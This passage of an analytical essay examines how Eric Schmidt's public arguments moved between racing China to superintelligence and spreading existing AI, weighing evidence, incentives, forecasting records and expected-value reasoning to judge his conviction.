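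Abiri, a law professor, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to describe the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His evidence includes official speeches and companies' submissions to the government, such as one in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". He grants for the sake of argument that the race is real, but concludes that deregulation wouldn't make a country safer, partly because rivals catch up within months.

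Abiri thinks the belief survives because it serves powerful interests, but his article is mainly about whether deregulation works and offers much less evidence about motives. A lobbying document shows what a company wants officials to believe, and the company may believe it too. The argument also doesn't always succeed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban never became law.

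Amadori and colleagues studied arguments instead of lobbying, collecting experts' public statements and sorting them into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence gains overwhelming power. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of it. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the existing economic or political order. They acknowledge that many experts hedge across these categories. *Superintelligence Strategy* fits the first two, since it describes both a strategic monopoly and a loss of control. The taxonomy helps describe Schmidt's positions, but it doesn't follow individuals over time, so it can't explain why someone's position changed.

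Schmidt has a commercial interest in the subject. He told Diamandis that he had started a data-centre company with friends, and that he had testified to Congress about an estimated shortage of 92 gigawatts of electricity by 2030. He said a gigawatt of data centres and equipment costs about $50 billion, so using 92 gigawatts would cost about $4.6 trillion. A data-centre owner would like Congress to help supply that power.

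This interest doesn't favour either argument, because a data centre makes money whether it is used to train a superintelligence or to answer questions from a hospital. Google has similarly mixed interests. Its cloud business, which earns money from adoption, grew by 82% in a recent quarter, but Pichai told Big Technology that Google was giving up some cloud revenue so that its frontier researchers could have more computing power.

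The adoption argument also benefits some companies. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column from July 2026, described a split between people who think the superintelligence race is all that matters and people who want to spread "good-enough AI" through the economy. It accused the heads of Palantir, Microsoft and Apple of attacking the leading AI laboratories to protect their own businesses. The column offers little evidence for this beyond the criticism being convenient for them. Both arguments are convenient for some of their supporters, so convenience alone isn't enough to discredit either one.

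Incentives are an especially weak explanation for the March 2025 paper. A Manhattan Project for AI would probably have been very good for Wang's company, but he signed a paper opposing one. His move to Meta doesn't explain his interest in superintelligence either, because he joined in June, three months after the paper appeared.

Meta's interests could explain why Wang later praised Zuckerberg's call to put most computing power into serving customers, which TheWrap reported. A company that trails its rivals would gain if they all spent less on AI self-improvement. But if Wang had called for a faster race instead, critics could have cited Meta's enormous spending on data centres as the reason. Because Meta's interests could explain either position, Wang's praise doesn't support this explanation.

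Someone with a financial interest in AI may still be sincere. People who believe AI will transform the economy have a good reason to invest in it, so the belief may come first. Aschenbrenner, for instance, published his forecast before starting his hedge fund. Better evidence of insincerity would be a private statement that contradicted the public one, or an argument that changed whenever the author's investments did.

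Political fashion is easier to test as an explanation, because the president's vocabulary changed. By November 2026 Trump was using "superintelligence" as another word for AI, and Common Dreams had to explain that Wang didn't mean it that way. If these authors were following Washington, they should have taken up the word after Trump did. But Wang and Schmidt had been using it since at least March 2025, and Sullivan built an essay around it in January 2026. Because some people now use the word for any AI, we can infer very little about what a writer expects from his adopting it.

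Schmidt also remained concerned about adoption when the word became popular. In late 2026 he complained that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits", according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. He and Xu had made a similar complaint in August 2025, when they wrote that the fixation on AGI was alienating the public.

### Which explanations hold up

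New evidence about China best explains why Schmidt gave adoption so much attention in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 before the May op-ed, the release was a sensible reason to reconsider, and Schmidt's own account in September supports this explanation. He had worried in 2022 about the world depending on Chinese platforms, so R1 probably strengthened a concern he already had.

Schmidt switched his main argument three times between March and August 2025. The best explanation for such quick changes is that he chose different subjects, and co-authors to suit them. Someone persuaded by new evidence would normally change position once and keep it until more evidence arrived, and neither AI nor China changed direction three times in those months. He more likely held both views throughout and wrote about whichever suited the project.

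Evidence about AI's capabilities ranks third, because it can't explain Schmidt's adoption argument but may explain why he sounded less sure about AGI from August 2025 to March 2026. Audience ranks fourth, because he made both arguments to newspaper readers and to technology crowds. Commercial incentives are the hardest to rank. They could have influenced everything he wrote, but they gave him reason to make either argument, so the dates can't show whether they did.

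The available evidence isn't enough to separate some of these explanations. Xu is Schmidt's China researcher, so her influence would look the same in print as that of new facts about China. She also co-wrote both of the 2025 New York Times op-eds, so we can't tell her effect from the newspaper's. The Shanghai conference and GPT-5 both fell in the month between "coming fast" and the August op-ed, and either could have made Schmidt more cautious. Drafts of the op-ed from before 7 August would help separate those two, since any doubts about AGI in them couldn't have come from GPT-5's reception.

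## What the shifts show about conviction

The timing of Schmidt's texts suggests that he held both views throughout 2025, but it is unclear how firmly he held either. Readers can look for three signs of conviction. A convinced author gives a claim roughly the same probability from month to month and changes it only for a reason. He recommends policies that make sense at that probability. He also risks something if he is wrong, for example by putting a forecast on record that anyone can check.

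A forecaster can lower the probability that superintelligence will arrive by a given date without changing his mind about anything. Suppose he gives it a 30% chance of arriving within five years, with the same chance each year. If a year passes without superintelligence or any other relevant news, he should lower the chance that it arrives by the original deadline to about 25%.

Readers easily mistake a confident tone for conviction. In April 2025 Schmidt said flatly that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, but he gave no probability. His remarks to journalists at Davos in January 2026 were less dramatic and more informative. According to El País (2026), he said that people in San Francisco expected AGI in two or three years, but that he thought it would take somewhat longer. He put superintelligence 10 or 20 years away and stressed that it might never come.

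Six months earlier, in Paris, Schmidt had predicted superintelligence within a decade, so his new range began about where the old one ended. A change of definition probably doesn't explain the difference, because at Davos he described superintelligence as computers smarter than all humans combined, and Mukherjee reported him using almost the same words in April 2025. He may have had good reasons for the later date, but he doesn't seem to have given them.

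Group statements are even weaker evidence of conviction. In 2026 Schmidt signed an 88-word letter, "We Must Act Now", with more than 200 economists, researchers and executives. Financial Express' *AI to become more powerful in 10 years?* reproduces the letter's first claim, that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". People who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 95% could both sign that. The vagueness probably helped the organisers collect signatures.

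### Three readings of a changing argument

Authors may move between the superintelligence and adoption arguments for different reasons, each of which would leave a different record in their writing. Some may be unsure which future will come and argue for each in turn. Others may be advocates who change their argument but keep the same conclusion. Others may write about whatever people are discussing at the time.

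| Reading | What readers would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure which future will come | Both arguments in the same period, with advice that allows for either | Certainty about one future, or advice that would be disastrous in the other |
| Fixed conclusion | The same demand each time, for a new reason | Admitting that the problem has eased, or that a favoured policy has failed |
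| Follows the moment | A new argument soon after each big news story | Making an argument before it is popular, or resisting it when it is |

The third reading fits Schmidt worst. Use of coding agents grew rapidly in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February, nine months after its release. In March Schmidt told an enthusiastic audience that self-improving AI had not arrived, whereas an author who followed the moment would have announced that it had. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he had spent the previous week reviewing research on recursive self-improvement, and he reported that scientists disagreed about how to achieve it and that laboratory tests worked only in limited cases.

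The first reading fits better, since Schmidt worried about both military surprise and Chinese platforms in 2022 and made both arguments in his December 2025 essay. But that reading is hard to refute, because an author who is unsure can write almost anything. His advice is a better test. In the March 2026 conversation, he said he wanted America to do "whatever it takes" to win the AI race and that he was "not suggesting slowing anything down". A year earlier, he had signed a paper arguing that a full-speed race to superintelligence would very probably end in a loss of control.

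Someone who still gave that danger a serious probability should have said what limits apply to "whatever it takes". Schmidt may have meant only the measures he went on to discuss, faster energy permits and more skilled immigrants, which would be sensible in either future.

### The same warning about China

Schmidt's warnings are the best evidence for the second reading. For nine years he has warned that America is losing to China or soon could be. In 2017 he blamed weak research funding, the lack of a national strategy and immigration rules. The World Economic Forum quotes him as saying that Iran produced some of the top computer scientists and that he wanted them working for Google.

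In March 2021 Eric Schmidt told a defence industry conference that "the United States is not playing to win". *Former Google CEO* (Fortnam, 2021) reported his warning that China could soon displace America as the world's technological leader and threaten its way of life. In a podcast episode released eight days earlier, he discussed where America had fallen short in 5G and how to build talent at home (Hoover Institution, *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War*, 2021).

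By late 2024 Eric Schmidt was worried about which country would reach AGI first, and by May 2025 about which would adopt AI fastest. In October 2026 he was worried about price. Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that he put China about six months behind but thought America was in effect already losing, because Chinese companies give their models away. He had given a similar warning at Davos, where he told Europeans that they would end up using Chinese models unless they spent heavily on an open model of their own.

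Schmidt's October remark is the most revealing. At Harvard in 2024, he said that a lead of a few months could grow into a profound advantage. Two years later, he estimated that America had such a lead but still thought it was losing, because he now judged the race by whose models people used rather than whose were better.

One innocent explanation for the shifts is that a real rivalry has several causes, which matter at different times. Schmidt couldn't have complained about free Chinese language models in 2017 because there were none worth fearing. Someone can give the same advice in different years for different good reasons. Some of Schmidt's reasons also stayed the same. He asked for more skilled immigration in 2017 and again in March 2026.

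Schmidt's response to news that doesn't suit him can help show whether he is an advocate or an honest observer of the rivalry. In March 2026 he praised the Trump administration for speeding up energy permits. In May he admitted that restricting China's access to chips, a policy he had strongly supported, was "largely beginning to not work". Meaning in History's *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*, a partisan blog post, reproduces the transcript. Schmidt said Chinese developers had come close to the best American models with much weaker chips by using software to get around the hardware's limits. He also said he had thought a year earlier that China was one to two years behind, but now accepted an estimate of less than six months.

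A convinced author who revises an estimate should give the old estimate, the new one and a reason for the change. Schmidt's old estimate, that China was one to two years behind, doesn't match what he said at the time. In April 2025 he put DeepSeek "in the same equivalence class" as the leading American models, and in May 2025 he and Xu described China as level or pulling ahead at the frontier. He may have told someone else that year that China was one to two years behind, but then he was giving different audiences very different estimates. Going by what he published, China had slipped from parity to almost six months behind, which would be good news for America, but his May 2026 account presented the change as bad news.

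His explanation for China's progress also changed. In October, according to Dünya, he said that Chinese companies were using smuggled or stolen chips and training their models on the answers of Western ones. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different policies, because stricter enforcement would help against smuggling but do little about clever software.

The second reading therefore fits Schmidt's writing about China fairly well. He can admit that one of his policies is failing, but he almost always concludes that America must try harder. The reading fits his writing about superintelligence badly, because his conclusion there changed. He first opposed a race for sole control and later wanted America to win "the AI race", though it is unclear what he meant by that phrase.

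### What a 30% chance would justify

A person can consistently urge a government both to prepare for superintelligence and to spread existing AI. Suppose preparation costs 10 points and prevents 100 points of harm if superintelligence arrives within five years, but achieves nothing otherwise. An adoption programme also costs 10 points. It brings 40 points of benefit if superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time, but none if it does, because the new systems make the programme obsolete.

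At a 30% chance of superintelligence, preparation is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 points on average and adoption is worth 0.7 × 40 − 10 = 18, so the government should do both.

| Chance of superintelligence within five years | Average value of preparation | Average value of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | 28 |
| 25% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 20 | 18 |
| 90% | 80 | −6 |

With these invented numbers, anyone who puts the chance between 10% and 75% should support both policies, so arguing for both reveals very little about what an author expects. The order of importance changes at about 29%, so someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 25% would start putting adoption first. One uneventful year would be enough to lower an estimate that much, so a shift that looks dramatic in two headlines could come from a very small change of mind.

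The probability of superintelligence matters most when a government can't pursue both strategies. For example, nobody can recall published weights, so an official might let developers release the weights of powerful models if the chance of superintelligence is 5%, but refuse if it is 30%.

Schmidt should have told readers how likely he thought superintelligence was and what his advice assumed about it. In August 2025, for example, he could have written that he thought superintelligence had a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and that his advice on adoption assumed it wouldn't. Readers of both the March paper and the August op-ed would then have known how the two fitted together. Sullivan and Feldman do state such conditions in their scenarios, but they don't give the odds.

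Some researchers would object that nobody can honestly assign a probability to superintelligence. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed a way to plan when people can't agree on the odds, or even on how the world works. Planners test a policy against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change it so that it does tolerably well in most of those futures. Similarly, London's long-term flood plan for the Thames keeps several kinds of defence available and bases the choice between them on how fast the sea rises.

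Zvi Mowshowitz reasoned similarly in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026. He called a plan bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, and equally bad if it has no fallback when superintelligence takes longer. But he also gave a rough estimate, putting the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 a little below 50%. Deep uncertainty justifies giving a wide range. It also makes stating the conditions more important, because a planner who can't say how likely a future is needs to know which policies would fail in it.

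### How experts defend missed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts predicted less accurately than simple statistical rules. Those who explained events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Journalists and audiences like a clear story told with confidence, which may be why the less accurate experts became better known.

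Tetlock also found that many experts barely changed their minds when they were wrong. They said that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate a threat than to ignore it.

Almost any warning about China can be defended as the right mistake. Schmidt's 2017 forecast implied that China would catch up soon after 2022, but in 2026 he still put it about six months behind. He could say that China nearly caught up, or that it would have done so if nobody had listened to people like him. The second claim might be true, since Congress adopted many of his commission's proposals. But no outcome can count against a forecaster who says the warning worked if America stays ahead and was correct if it falls behind.

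People who say a forecast is merely late are sometimes right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, the window for Schmidt's prediction about programmers would run from April 2026 to April 2028. That extra time would be easier to justify if he had said in advance how late the prediction could be before it counted as wrong.

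Todd's results also complicate the usual lesson from Tetlock. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, so a cautious expert with a good record elsewhere may still be wrong about AI. Todd underestimated it too. His March 2025 article, which critics had accused of repeating company hype, included numbers he could check later, and he found that its figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

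### What an author could publish

An author's investments are weak evidence of what he believes. Schmidt owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to 聯合新聞網's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美國六個月 但大陸正贏得AI大戰*. That stake would be worth almost $10 billion at the company's last private valuation. He would lose a lot if AI disappointed everyone, but Anthropic could prosper by selling ordinary AI to businesses, and Schmidt himself points to its paying customers as proof that the boom is real. Google is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Big Technology, though its chief executive thinks full recursive self-improvement is far away. Schmidt also runs the rocket company Relativity Space, and joked to Diamandis that this was why he favoured data centres in space. Both Relativity Space and his data-centre company could make money whether or not superintelligence arrives.

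Published texts, too, show only what an author chose to tell readers, and he may have left out his doubts or exaggerated them. Two people with opposite private beliefs could have signed the same op-ed. An author can also publish a probability he doesn't believe, but if he publishes many, doing so will make his forecasts less accurate.

An author who publishes forecasts he doesn't believe should expect a worse Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose he privately believes that something has a 60% chance but publishes 30%. Given his beliefs, his expected score is 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33. If he had published 60%, it would be 0.24. A single forecast can't expose him, because he might get lucky, but over dozens of forecasts he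 should expect a worse average than if he had published what he believed.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, gives readers much more evidence than Schmidt does. At the end of 2025 it moved its forecast dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using its AI coders went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their stated reasons included faster growth in the length of tasks AI could complete.

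Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their position again in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that month. They looked for faults in the model rather than put the result down to chance. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they called for a pause or a much slower pace.

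This group has changed its mind more often than Schmidt, but each time it published the old estimate, the new one and the reason. Mowshowitz could therefore object that the evidence had been available for months and that the group had now gone somewhat too far. The forecast may turn out to be badly wrong, and if so, that will be clear by the end of 2027.

Schmidt has already supplied a test for such a forecast. In March 2026 he described real recursive self-improvement as a system that people could tell to start, learn everything, discover things and report back. "That query doesn't work yet," he said. He could add a date and a probability, and say which of his recommendations he would drop if a system passed the test. He could also explain why his estimate for superintelligence moved from within a decade to 10 or 20 years away. If he did say in November that self-improvement was under way,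 he could say whether that query now works.
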